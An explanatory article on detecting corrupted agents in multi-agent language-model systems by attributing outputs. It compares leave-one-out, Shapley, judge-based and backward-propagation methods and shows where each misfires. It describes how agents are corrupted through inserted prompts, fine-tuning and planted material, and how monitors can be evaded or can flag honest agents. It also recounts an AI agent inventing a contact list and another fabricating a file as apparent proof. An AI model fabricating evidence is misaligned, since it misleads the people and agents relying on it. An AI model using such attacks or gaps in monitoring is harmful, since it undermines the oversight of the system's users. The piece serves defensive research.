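# Finding corrupted agents in a multi-agent system by attributing its output, and where contribution-based defences fail

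## What it means to trace an output back to one agent

A multi-agent system is software in which several AI agents work on a task and can affect what the others do or know. An agent here is one large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, with its own role and its own instructions (its prompt). Agents may exchange messages, hand each other subtasks, or read and write the same files. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, counts all of these as links. Together the agents usually deliver one result, such as a piece of code, a summary, or an answer to an exam question.

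An attacker who controls one agent in such a system, or the instructions it follows, can use it to pull the whole team towards a wrong or harmful result, partly through its own vote and partly through its effect on the honest agents. Some defences try to find the corrupted agent by working back from the result. They estimate how much each agent contributed, then give less weight to the agents whose contribution looks wrong, or remove them. Whether this can work depends a good deal on what "contributed" means, and researchers use the word in at least three different senses.

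### Five agents and a vote

In a simple multi-agent system, five agents answer a multiple-choice question with options A to D. Each agent first answers alone and gives a short reason. It then reads the other four agents' answers and reasons, and answers again. The most common second answer becomes the team's answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) defines this procedure formally for any number of agents and rounds. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test their defence on a similar procedure in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation*. Their five agents run on the same model but have different prompts, and one is assigned to spot wrong answers in the team. Between the first and last answers, each agent writes a suggestion to each of the others.

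Aggregation is the rule that turns five answers into one. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, reports that 46.4% of the systems it covers use majority voting and 5.2% use weighted voting. Other systems give the answers to a coordinating model, which writes the final one. Majority voting usually picks the most frequent answer, even if it falls short of a majority, so two votes out of five can win if the other three answers are all different.

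Tracing an output to one agent is harder when agents read each other's answers, because agent 2's second answer may be partly agent 5's work. Without this reading round, each vote would belong to the agent that cast it. It is also unclear how much the reading round improves the results. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites a proof by Hu and colleagues that discussion beats a plain vote under certain conditions, and a result by Choi and colleagues that discussion among symmetrical agents does not change the expected number of right answers.

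The topology of a team is the pattern of who may send messages to whom. Here each of the five agents reads the other four, which makes 5 × 4 = 20 one-way links. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) lists chains, rings, hierarchies and random networks as alternatives. Some of its tests join five agents by six links drawn at random from the ten possible pairs. The topology limits where an error can spread. In a chain, an error from agent 5 can reach agent 1 only through the three agents between them.

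A graph of the fully connected team with one dot per agent has loops, because agent 1 influences agent 2 and agent 2 influences agent 1. To work out how much of agent 2's answer came from agent 1, you would first need to know how much of agent 1's came from agent 2. Wu and colleagues remove the loops by drawing each agent once per round. A message that agent *i* sends in round *t* becomes an arrow from *i*'s dot in round *t* to the receiver's dot in round *t* + 1. Every arrow moves forward one round, so no path can return to its starting point. This kind of graph is called a directed acyclic graph.

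With *n* agents and *T* rounds, this message graph has *nT* dots, which is ten for the plain five-agent team and fifteen for the version with a round of suggestions. The plain team's graph has twenty arrows, or twenty-five counting those for each agent's memory of its own first answer. The vote comes at the end and combines all the second answers. A calculation can start at the vote and work back through the graph one round at a time without looping.

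### How an agent becomes corrupted, and why the others follow

The simplest route is the prompt. An attacker slips in extra instructions, for example to defend a wrong option with a plausible explanation, and Wu and colleagues use an attack of this kind as their default. The attacker can also go after the model itself and fine-tune it, which means training it further until it produces rigorous-looking arguments for false conclusions. A clean prompt is then no protection. Or the attacker leaves both alone and plants false material where the agent will look for facts: in a document, a search result, a shared file. (Some attackers leave every agent intact and alter the messages in transit, which raises problems of its own.)

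False material can mislead agents even when there is no attacker. Reid and colleagues recount a case from 2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file store. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Claude Sonnet, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a matching name, and every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. Nobody had tampered with o3, so it counts as an honest agent that made a mistake, but the mistake did about as much harm as sabotage could have.

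Several things can lead honest agents to go along with a corrupted one. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) tests agents that face at least one disagreeing peer, showing them the peers' full messages, only the answers, the reasoning with the answer removed, or no peer message. The reasoning had most of the influence. Apparent authorship also mattered, since relabelling a text as the receiver's own, with the wording unchanged, had a much larger effect than changing the text's position. Reid and colleagues add that agents tend to drift towards whatever the others seem to agree on, and that they can share blind spots. They cite a study of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

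An attack can make a team of agents less accurate than a single agent. In Wu and colleagues' test with GPT-4o, a team of five agents answered 88.4% of a set of exam questions correctly without an attack and 76.3% under attack. A single GPT-4o answered 83.3% correctly.

### Three things called contribution

Suppose B is the right answer, and an attacker who controls agent 5 wants the system to answer C. In the first round, agents 1, 2 and 3 answer B. Agent 4 makes an honest mistake and answers C. Agent 5 answers C with a fluent false argument. After the reading round, agent 1 stays with B, but the false argument persuades agents 2 and 3, and C wins by four votes to one.

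| Agent | First answer | Second answer | Did the output change because of it? | Does the output agree with it? | Did it make the error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | no | no | no |
| 2 | B | C | no | yes | no, it followed |
| 3 | B | C | no | yes | no, it followed |
| 4 | C | C | no | yes | yes |
| 5 (corrupted) | C | C | yes | yes | yes |

The column on change shows what would happen if the task were rerun with one agent missing. Without agent 5, there is no false argument, agents 2 and 3 stay with B, and B wins three to one. Without agent 4, the argument still persuades agents 2 and 3, and C wins three to one. C also wins if any of the other agents is removed. This is contribution in the sense of influence, which leave-one-out tests measure, as does the Shapley value (an average of an agent's effect over all the orders in which the team could be assembled). *Agents that Matter*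 (2026) also uses this sense. In one of its methods, a judge model (a separate language model that does the scoring) reads the transcripts and decides whether the task would still succeed without certain agents.

It is hard to tell from a log whether one agent influenced another. Agent 2's switch from B to C after seeing C is weak evidence of influence, because models often change their answers when given a second try. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) tests for this by having each agent revisit its first answer under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing only its peers' answers, and after seeing their reasoning as well. In 487 cases, the agent kept its answer under the first two conditions and adopted a peer's answer only under the third. Those switches are reasonable evidence of influence because they didn't happen when the agent reconsidered alone.

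Agreement is much easier to measure. Wu and colleagues begin their calculation by giving +1 to each agent whose last answer matches the team's and −1 to the rest. A separate model then scores individual exchanges as 1, 0 or −1. They call the result a contribution score, but they prompt that model to judge only whether an advisor agrees with the assistant it is responding to. Their later steps do much more than count agreements, but they still start from agreement, which can arise without any influence. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) compares the majority view that groups of agents reach with the answer the underlying model gives when prompted directly. The two match closely, so five copies of one model may agree because each would have given the same answer anyway.

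The last column, fault, is the subject of research on failure attribution, which aims to identify the agent and the step that caused a failed run. The verdict depends on the rule for assigning blame, and papers use different rules. *VerifyMAS* (2026) instructs its model to leave out agents that only followed a faulty one, unless their own action added to the failure, and this clears agents 2 and 3. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places the fault at the point where failure became inevitable, but if an agent had the job of catching mistakes and missed one, the blame moves to that agent. If agent 3 had that job, it would be at fault, although it is honest and its only failing was to believe agent 5. This rule is sensible for a developer who wants to know which part to repair, but using it to find an attacker would mean removing the wrong agent.

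Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) complain in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that the field has never settled what it is attributing, and that studies conflate where a failure appears, what triggered it and which party is responsible. Even a precise definition may not identify a single agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a counterfactual test and notes that several agent-and-step pairs in one run can pass it.

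Influence looks like the best guide in the example because it picks out only agent 5, which is partly luck. If agents 2 and 3 gave way only when they saw two peers at C, removing agent 4 would save the answer just as removing agent 5 would. Agent 4, which made an honest mistake, would then look as influential as agent 5, the attacker. If instead the false argument persuaded nobody, B would win three to two, agent 5 would have no influence on the result, and there would be no failure to attribute. Agent 5 is corrupted because of who gave it its instructions, and none of the three measures depends on that.

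### What a defence takes for granted

All of this requires a complete log. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of an incomplete one on 220 failed runs in which experts had marked the responsible component and step. Their best method for reading static logs named the right component in 66% of cases when given the full record and in 54% when given only the outputs. For the exact step, the figures were 30% and 17%. They also reviewed 184 cases from Who&When, an older benchmark that records only outputs, and judged that nobody could reliably assign the failure in at least 21% of them. They tested models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may read logs better, but a better model still can't recover an input that nobody recorded. In the AI Village, the false belief spread through a file, so a graph built only from chat messages would have had no arrow showing that transfer.

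A complete log of what the agents wrote may still be misleading about what they represent internally. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examines the internal representations of agents that gave in to a unanimous majority. In three of four models, some of these agents still represented the premise they had stopped stating. Agent 2 may therefore agree with C less than agent 4 does, even though both voted for it.

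Each message must also carry its real sender's name. If agent 5 can post its argument under agent 1's name, every method above attributes the damage to agent 1. Reid and colleagues want identities specific enough to distinguish two running copies of the same agent, which a shared account cannot provide.

Tracing a bad output to one agent also requires a way to judge the output, because an agent that talks the team out of a mistake scores as high on influence as one that talks it into a mistake. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore give each team answer a reward between −1 and 1 and divide it among the agents by contribution, so that a large contribution to a bad answer reduces trust in that agent. Somebody has to set that reward, and outside exams the right answer is usually what the team was supposed to find. The culprit is also harder to identify without the right answer. In Chen and colleagues'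 tests, agent-level accuracy fell from 65.9% to 59.1% when the method did not have it.

Without an answer key, a defence has to trust either most of the agents or a judge. Wu and colleagues flag agents whose scores lie far from the others', and they exclude attacks beyond the Byzantine threshold, the share of bad members above which a group can no longer reach sound agreement. In the example, four of the five agents back C by the time of the vote, so a crude rule that flags the odd one out would name agent 1, the only agent still right. Ebrahimi and colleagues do not assume an honest majority and test teams in which three of the five agents are adversaries. Their system relies instead on an outside judge model, which may share the agents' blind spots, and they state that they trust the coordinating model when one writes the final answer.

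### How to score a defence

The detection rate is the share of attacked runs in which the defence correctly names the corrupted agent. Some papers, including Wu and colleagues', call this monitor accuracy. The false alarm rate is the share of clean runs in which the defence flags an honest agent. Answer accuracy is the share of tasks that the whole team gets right. It is informative only when measured both with and without an attack, because a defence that silences agents may also suppress good advice.

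A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. A defence that flags agent 5 on every question has a 100% detection rate whenever agent 5 is the corrupted one, but its false alarm rate is also 100%. If a defence accuses agent 4 when agent 5 is corrupted, that counts as a missed detection and does not affect the false alarm rate, which covers only clean runs. A wrong accusation excludes an honest agent in both clean and attacked runs.

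Answer accuracy can differ from both. Wu and colleagues' defence identified the attacker in 90.7% of cases on the five-agent exam task and raised accuracy under attack from 76.3% to 85.4%, most of the way to the 88.4% achieved without an attack. But if a defence correctly identifies agent 5 only after agents 2 and 3 have changed their answers, and then just removes agent 5's vote, C still wins by three votes to one.

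## Measuring contribution by removing or replacing an agent

The most direct way to measure an agent's influence is to run the team again without it and compare the results. In the five-voter example, if a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the full team scores 0. Removing agent 5 raises the score to 1, while removing any other agent leaves it at 0.

Write *v*(*S*) for the score of a team *S*, and *N* for the full team. The leave-one-out value of agent *i* is then

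LOO(*i*) = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*)

which gives −1 for agent 5 and 0 for everyone else. A negative value means that the team does better without the agent. (Some papers subtract the other way round, so it is worth checking the sign before comparing figures.)

Leave-one-out removes one agent at a time from the full team, so it can miss the contributions of agents that do the same job. Suppose the answer depends on one fact, and agents 1 and 2 both supply it. Removing either one does no harm, so both get 0, even though the team would fail if both were removed. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives this as a reason why removal tests underestimate redundant agents. Corrupted agents can escape detection in the same way. If agents 4 and 5 make the same false argument, removing one leaves the other to make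 it, and both may get 0.

### Averaging over smaller teams

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide winnings among the players of a game, measures what an agent adds to smaller teams as well as to the full one. Suppose the agents join an empty team one at a time, and the team is scored after each one joins. Each agent gets credit for the change in score when it joins. Its Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order, and five agents have 5! = 120 orders.

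In many of these orders, agent *i* finds the same agents in the room when it arrives, so the calculation can go team by team:

φ(*i*) = the sum, over every team *S* that lacks *i*, of [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

*n* is the number of agents in the full team and |*S*| is the number in *S*. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*. With five agents, this weight is 1/5 when *S* is empty, 1/20 for each team of one, 1/30 for each team of two, 1/20 for each team of three, and 1/5 when *S* contains all four other agents. Leave-one-out uses only the last case.

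The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. The agents' values add up to the full team's score minus the score of an empty team. Two agents that make the same difference to every team get the same value. An agent that never makes a difference gets 0. If the score is the sum of two other scores, such as one for accuracy and one for safety, each agent's value is the sum of its values for those two. None of these conditions depends on whether an agent is corrupted. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) treats negative values as a useful way to penalise agents that make the system worse, but an honest agent that hinders the team can also have a negative value.

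Some variants of the Shapley value account for a team's structure. The Owen value is for agents that belong to groups. The groups enter in random order, and all of one group's members enter before the next group starts. The Myerson value accounts for which agents can communicate with each other. If a team splits into parts with no link between them, it scores each part separately and adds the scores to get the team's score.

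### Three corrupted agents against two honest ones

Now suppose three of the five agents are corrupted and vote for the same wrong answer, while the two honest agents vote for the right one. Suppose also that the agents vote without reading each other's answers, which keeps the arithmetic simple. A team scores 1 if more than half of its agents are right and 0 otherwise, so ties and the empty team score 0.

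The full team has two right votes out of five and scores 0. Removing an honest agent leaves one right vote out of four, which also scores 0. Removing a corrupted agent leaves two out of four, a tie, which scores 0 as well. Leave-one-out therefore gives all five agents a value of 0.

In the Shapley value, an honest agent contributes when it joins a tied team and gives it a majority. The empty team counts as tied and has a weight of 1/5. The only other tied teams consist of the other honest agent and one of the three corrupted agents. There are three of these, each with a weight of 1/30, so the honest agent's Shapley value is 1/5 + 3/30 = 0.3.

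A corrupted agent lowers the score when it joins a team where the right answer leads by exactly one vote. There are four such teams: two with a single honest agent, and two with both honest agents and one other corrupted agent. Each has a weight of 1/20, so each corrupted agent gets −4/20 = −0.2. The five values add up to 2 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.2 = 0, the score of the full team, as they should.

The Shapley value distinguished honest agents from corrupted ones where leave-one-out did not, but the calculation used the right answer. Suppose that answer is unknown, and the defence instead gives a team a score of 1 if a strict majority of its members agree with the answer the full group chose. The full group chose the wrong answer, but it now scores 1. A corrupted agent raises the score whenever it joins a tied team. It gets 1/5 for the empty team, 4/30 for the four teams with one honest and one corrupted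 agent, and 1/5 for the team of all four other agents, so its Shapley value is about 0.53. An honest agent now lowers the score whenever it joins a team where the wrong answer leads by one vote. There are six such teams, each with a weight of 1/20, so its Shapley value is −0.3.

| How a team scores 1 | Method | Each honest agent | Each corrupted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of it is right | Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
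| Most of it is right | Shapley | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Most of it agrees with the group's answer | Leave-one-out | 0 | +1 |
| Most of it agrees with the group's answer | Shapley | −0.3 | +0.53 |

A defence that removes agents with negative values would now remove the two honest ones. A team with three honest and two corrupted agents, scored against the right answer, produces exactly the same values of +0.53 for each agent in the majority and −0.3 for each agent in the minority. Someone who sees only these values cannot tell whether the majority is honest. The Shapley formula divides up whatever score it receives, even a bad one, so the sign of a contribution is reliable only if the score uses a standard of correctness from outside the team, such as an answer key or a set of software tests.

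### The cost of running all those teams

When five agents vote without talking, their recorded votes are enough to calculate the score of every possible team. If the agents read each other's answers, each team has to do the task again. A group of *n* agents contains 2ⁿ possible teams, counting the empty one, so five agents make 32 teams, ten make 1,024, and twenty make more than a million. Leave-one-out needs only *n* + 1 runs, one with the full team and one with each agent removed.

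Jiang and colleagues counted the model calls for a team of three agents answering medical questions. Exact Shapley values took 95.9 calls per question on average and leave-one-out took 54.8, while a single ordinary run took 13.7.

A rerun can reuse part of the original run. Yang and colleagues propose replaying the recorded messages up to where the removed agent first spoke. From there, the remaining agents write new messages, and the removed agent does nothing or gives a fixed baseline reply. This saves a lot of computation if the removed agent joined late, but much less in a debate where every agent speaks in the first round. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

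Re-running a team also introduces noise, because language models don't give the same response every time and a small change early on can alter everything after it. If a team solves about half of 100 tasks, its measured success rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The difference between two such teams' rates has a standard error of about 7 points if their runs are independent. Using the same tasks for both teams and repeating the runs reduces this error. But a defence can't average over tasks to find which agent spoiled one answer, so it would have to run the same question many times.

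### When leave-one-out is good enough

*Agents that Matter* is the broadest comparison of these methods so far. It had no attacker and no corrupted agents, because its purpose was to find out which agents to change in order to improve a system. Most of this research has the same purpose. (Ebrahimi and colleagues are an exception, since they build contribution values, including Shapley values, into a trust score that they test against adversaries.)

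The study used four benchmarks. In PlanCraft, agents craft items in a Minecraft-like game, and in WorkBench they do office tasks involving calendars, emails and customer records. In BrowseComp-Plus, they answer research questions using a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, and in LiveCodeBench they solve programming contest problems. Teams had four or five workers with different roles, all running on GPT-5.4, and attempted 100 tasks per benchmark in each of three runs.

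The workers were arranged in one of four topologies. In the independent topology, they worked alone and the system returned the first successful attempt. In the decentralised one, they shared their findings with each other between rounds. In the centralised one, an orchestrator agent assigned subtasks, read the workers' findings and wrote the final answer. The hybrid topology had both an orchestrator and direct links between workers.

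Leave-one-out and Shapley ranked the agents in a fairly similar order. Their average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.66 and 0.82, depending on how the study intervened on the agents. (The lowest figure is 0.63 in an appendix.) The rankings from Shapley, Owen and Myerson, the three methods computed from many teams, were more similar to each other, with correlations of 0.76 to 1.0.

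Shapley used 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) as leave-one-out. The ratio was only 2.2 to 3.3 when the study actually removed agents, presumably because many of the teams that Shapley needs are small and use few tokens. On BrowseComp-Plus, removing agents cost about $1,860 per run across the four topologies with leave-one-out and $4,160 with Shapley.

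The leave-one-out ranking, which takes less computation than the Shapley ranking, was also nearly as useful in practice. The study changed agents one after another in the order each method gave and averaged the success rate along the way. This measure was typically around 0.38, and leave-one-out was only 0.004 behind Shapley on average.

Much of the agreement comes from teams with one agent that no other agent can replace. In LiveCodeBench, only the Coder can write the program. Every team without it fails, so any sensible method ranks it first. When the study kept such essential agents in every team and recalculated the Shapley values, the correlation among the remaining agents fell by 0.113 on average.

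The methods diverged most where two agents were interchangeable. WorkBench has two agents with the same customer-records and email role, and adding the second to an otherwise full team brings no further gain. Leave-one-out gave most agents there a value close to 0, while Shapley also credited them for what they did in smaller teams. When agents were removed rather than replaced, the correlation was 0.50 in the independent topology and 0.10 in the decentralised one. Leave-one-out showed the same weakness in the three-against-two example, where it gave every agent 0. So the good agreement between the methods in teams with one essential agent is weak evidence that leave-one-out will work in teams where several corrupted agents back each other up.

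### What takes the agent's place

The study intervened on agents in four ways: it removed the agent, used a judge model to estimate the effect of the agent's absence, replaced the agent's underlying model with GPT-OSS-120B, or gave the agent a prompt improved by an automatic optimiser. These interventions give different results for which agents matter. The middle columns below show what each would do to a corrupted agent. These effects follow from the definitions, since the study included no corrupted agents.

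| Intervention | Takes away a malicious prompt? | Takes away a tampered model? | Rank correlation of leave-one-out and Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | yes | yes | 0.82 |
| Imagined removal | only in the judge's estimate | only in the judge's estimate | 0.70 |
| Model replacement | no | yes | 0.66 |
| Prompt optimisation | perhaps, if the new prompt drops the attacker's text | no | 0.77 |

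Replacing an agent's model keeps its prompt. If an attacker has inserted instructions into that prompt, the new model will receive them too, and the agent may go on doing harm. Its value would then be close to 0, as if nothing were wrong with it. Replacing the prompt instead leaves in place a model that someone has fine-tuned to mislead. Removing the agent deals with both attacks, but it also removes the agent's role in the system.

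The choice between removing and replacing an agent matters most for orchestrators. In every centralised and hybrid system in the study, removing the orchestrator did more harm than removing any other agent, lowering the success rate by a Shapley average of 16 to 34 percentage points. Giving the orchestrator a different model generally made little difference, with effects ranging from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 3.

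The study also measured how evenly importance was spread across the agents, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. On PlanCraft, removing agents gave a score of 0.58 in the centralised topology and 0.60 in the hybrid one, while model replacement gave 0.93 and 0.82.

A high removal value is therefore poor evidence that an orchestrator is honest. Suppose a corrupted orchestrator spoils one answer in ten and handles the rest properly. The team may fail at most tasks without an orchestrator, so the corrupted one could have the highest removal value of any member. Comparing it with a clean replacement would be a much better test.

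*Agent That Matters*, a 2026 conference abstract that takes a similar approach, gives an example from MetaGPT, a system that organises agents like a software company. On two coding benchmarks, the Product Manager was a veto player, an agent without which no team succeeds. The QA Engineer, whose job is to find faults in the other agents' work, had a negligible or negative effect. A defence that removed the agents with the lowest contributions would therefore remove the QA Engineer first.

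Honest agents can thus have negative values. In *Agents that Matter*, removing an agent had a positive Shapley effect on success in only seven of 80 combinations of agent, benchmark and topology, and the effect never exceeded 1.7 percentage points. An agent that did serious damage on most tasks would probably have stood out among these results. But on WorkBench, the agent that leave-one-out ranked as most worth removing was honest, and removing it raised success by 3.5 points and cut token use by 26.5%.

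The best intervention depends on what the result is for. When the study used removal values to choose one agent to receive a better prompt, the average success rate was 44.2%. When it chose by testing the better prompts themselves, the rate was 48.0%. An agent's value also depends on the goal. In a medical team, the agents that helped with diagnosis were often not the ones that helped with ethics.

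### Imagining the absence

Asking a model what would have happened without an agent takes less computation than rerunning the system without it. Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection*, add one more round of questions after a debate has finished. In this round, each agent updates its answer while ignoring everything that one named agent wrote. The change in the answers approximates the effect of removing that agent.

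*Agents that Matter* compared its judge model's predictions with the results of actually removing agents. On PlanCraft, the two disagreed in 30 to 52% of cases. In most of these errors, the judge predicted that the reduced team would succeed when it failed. Overestimating the reduced team makes the removed agent look less useful than it was, or even harmful, which is a serious problem for a defence that looks for harmful agents.

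A stronger judge did not help, as GPT-5.4 overestimated success more than the smaller GPT-5-mini did. The study also tried giving the judge a detailed rubric, having it revise its first prediction, and taking a vote over several predictions, but none of these consistently improved the match. In the PlanCraft teams with an orchestrator, these variants overestimated the average success rate by 43 to 47 percentage points, when the true averages were 11 to 15%.

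Some of the disagreement is unavoidable, because repeating the real removals also gives somewhat different results. On PlanCraft, the rank correlation between repetitions was 0.76 to 0.86. The judges' rank correlation with the real results was often much lower, and in the hybrid topology it was close to zero for their basic version. They did best on LiveCodeBench with independent workers, where a judge only has to infer that a team without the Coder has nobody to write the program.

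These results do not directly test Cui and colleagues' procedure, which puts the question to the debaters themselves, but that may be no easier. If agent 5's argument has persuaded agent 2, agent 2 must ignore both the argument and whatever it came to believe because of it. *Agent That Matters* also found that imagined removal was not a faithful substitute for real removal. It reports that imagined removal used significantly more tokens, whereas in the larger study, imagined removal for all the teams needed for Shapley values cost about $27 per run on PlanCraft, compared with $705 for real removal.

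### Working out the values from one run

Jiang and colleagues use the record of a single run, without re-running the system or imagining how another run would go. A model traces each point that earns marks in the final answer back to the earlier statements it came from. For each point, the method lists the sets of agents whose statements were enough to produce it. It drops any set that contains a smaller sufficient set, then calculates Shapley values from the rest.

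In one example, agent B finds a key piece of evidence, agent C rewrites it, and agent E writes the answer from B's original. B and E together are enough to produce the answer, so the set that also includes C is excluded. B and E share the credit equally, and C gets none.

They compared this with exact Shapley values on 50 medical questions, using a different rank correlation (Kendall's), which usually comes out lower than the one above. The correlation was 0.814 for their method, 0.575 for leave-one-out, and 0.479 for a judge model that scored the agents' contributions as a whole. Their method needed no more calls than the judge. However, the three agents in this test solved separate parts of each question without interacting, and in theory the two kinds of value should agree in that situation. In a debate, the tracing model would have to detect that agent 2 changed its answer because of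 agent 5, and the text may not show this.

A second experiment comes closer to testing corruption, although it had no attacker either. The researchers inserted weak, medium or strong hallucinations (false statements) into each agent's work in turn and measured how far the team's score fell. They checked whether the agents that contributed most in a clean run also did the most damage when their work contained errors. The correlation was 0.87 for medium and strong hallucinations but 0.61 for weak ones. However, an agent that added little visible content could still make the whole system fail if its position gave it enough control, so a small contribution in clean runs does not make an agent safe to ignore.

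### Scoring single actions

A value for a whole agent does not show when it did the damage. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) instead calculated a Shapley value for every action. They studied three simulated societies: an economy where 10 agents decided whether to work and how much to spend, a market where 10 agents traded stock indices, and a social network where 20 agents posted and reacted to posts. There was no attacker, and the agents followed their ordinary instructions. To find runs that went badly wrong, the researchers picked those in which a measure of risk passed a threshold that experts had set. The measure was the recent size of errors in a simple forecast of inflation for the economy and of returns for the market, and the spread of opinions for the social network.

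Leaving an action out means replacing it with a safe one. Experts chose the safe actions, which are working and spending a fixed 80% in the economy, holding one's shares in the market, and neither posting nor reacting on the network. To score a set of actions, the researchers keep those actions as recorded, replace all others with safe ones, and rerun the simulation. They then compare the risk at the end with the risk at the end of a run with only safe actions.

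The kept actions stay the same even if the agents who took them would have chosen differently in the changed situation. The method can therefore detect effects that occur through prices or the simulation's opinion formulas, but not one agent's effect on another's decisions. In the five-agent vote, the method would still have agents 2 and 3 switch to C after agent 5's argument was removed.

Ten agents acting over about 34 steps take some 340 actions, which is too many to test every combination. So the researchers start from the all-safe run and restore the real actions one at a time in a random order, crediting each action with the resulting change in risk. They repeat this for 1,000 random orders and average the results, which takes roughly 340,000 simulations for one event.

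To check the sampling, they used a small version with four agents and five steps, where exact values can be computed. They compared the sampled values with the exact ones using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of values have the same proportions. The similarity was between 0.66 and 0.98 with ten sampled orders, and above 0.99 in every setting with 1,000. But the small version has only 20 actions, and nobody can check the accuracy this way with 340 actions.

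The researchers add up the action values by step, agent or type of behaviour, and use the totals to calculate five metrics. The ranges below cover five language models.

| Metric | What a high value means | Economy | Market | Social network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk latency | Most of the risk built up long before the event | 0.46 to 0.79 | 0.03 to 0.22 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| Concentration by agent | A few agents account for most of the effect | 0.46 to 0.61 | 0.43 to 0.51 | 0.33 to 0.40 |
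| Correlation of risk and instability | Agents with large effects also vary more from step to step | 0.68 to 0.85 | 0.51 to 0.81 | −0.13 to 0.65 |
| Synchronisation | Agents push the risk in the same direction at the same time | 0.37 to 0.60 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.42 to 0.73 |
| Concentration by behaviour | A few types of action account for most of the effect | 0.51 to 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.75 | 0.62 to 0.65 |

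The latency figures are the clearest result. In the economy, most of the actions that led to the event came well before it, while in the market and on the social network the risk built up just before it. A monitor that checked only the last few steps would miss most of the causes in the economy.

The concentration figures are Gini coefficients, the usual measure of inequality. With ten agents, a value of 0.4 could mean that two of them account for 60% of the total effect. That fits the researchers' conclusion that a small group usually drives the event. However, the calculation ignores the sign of each agent's total, so an agent that strongly reduced the risk counts as much as one that raised it.

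Their conclusion that agents tend to move together is weaker, because ten agents with equally large effects in random directions would score about 0.25 on synchronisation, and the market figures are barely above that. The correlation between risk and instability may also result partly from how the two are measured, since an agent whose actions all have tiny values cannot have a large total or a large spread.

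To test whether the Shapley values pointed to the right actions, the researchers replaced the three or ten highest-scoring actions with safe ones and measured how far the risk fell. In the economy simulation with GPT-4o mini, replacing the top three cut the risk by 36%, compared with 5% for AgenTracer, the next-best method. Across all simulations and models, the Shapley values gave the largest reduction in 24 of 30 comparisons. AgenTracer gave the largest in the other six, four of them on the social network. The test somewhat favours the Shapley method, which uses the same safe actions to calculate its values. Even so, replacing the top three actions in the economy with the Qwen-Plus model raised the risk by 32%. A Shapley value averages an action's effect over many combinations of actions, which can be quite different from the effect of changing three particular actions and leaving the rest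 in place.

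## Passing scores backwards through the recorded messages

Rerunning a team several times per question is too slow for a defence that has to act before anyone uses the answer. Backward Propagation Detection needs only one run because it scores messages the agents have already sent. Wu, Zhang and colleagues first described the method in *Monitoring LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Evaluation* (2025). Most of the results below come from their 2026 paper, a later version with more tests, which is also the source of the five-agent exam team in the first section.

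### From messages to scores

The calculation uses the message graph, in which each agent appears once per round. In the five-agent team, every agent first answers the question alone. Each agent then reviews the other four answers one at a time and writes a suggestion about each. In the last round, each agent reads the four suggestions addressed to it and gives its final answer. Twenty arrows run from the first answers to the agents who reviewed them, and twenty more from the suggestions to the final answers of the agents who received them.

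A judge model outside the team gives each of the 40 arrows a mark, written *g*(*i*→*j*) for the arrow from agent *i* to agent *j*. The mark is +1 if the receiver agreed with the message, −1 if it disagreed, and 0 if it was neutral. The judge marks a first answer by looking at the review that came back, and a suggestion by looking at whether the receiver's final answer agrees with the suggestion.

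The scoring starts in the last round, where an agent gets +1 if its answer matches the team's and −1 if it doesn't. It then works back one round at a time:

Score(*i*, *t*) = (1 ÷ *k*) × the sum, over every agent *j* that *i* sent a message to, of *g*(*i*→*j*) × Score(*j*, *t* + 1)

*k* is the number of agents that *i* sent messages to, which is four here. An agent's score rises when a high-scoring agent agrees with it or a low-scoring one disagrees with it. Wu and colleagues compare this to PageRank, which ranks a web page by the ranks of the pages linking to it.

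An agent's total is its average score over the rounds in which it took part. The last step measures how far that total lies from everyone else's:

Deviation(*i*) = (1 ÷ (*n* − 1)) × the sum, over every other agent *j*, of |Total(*i*) − Total(*j*)|

Totals run from −1 to 1, so the largest possible deviation is 2. The method flags any agent whose deviation is at least 1.5, the threshold that worked best in the tests, and cuts off its messages. The formula deliberately treats unusually high and unusually low totals alike, because an attacker should end up far below the other agents if they reject it and far above them if it wins them over.

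### Working through the five-agent team

The figures in this subsection come from applying the paper's formulas to simple cases, with the arrows drawn as above. They are not results from the paper.

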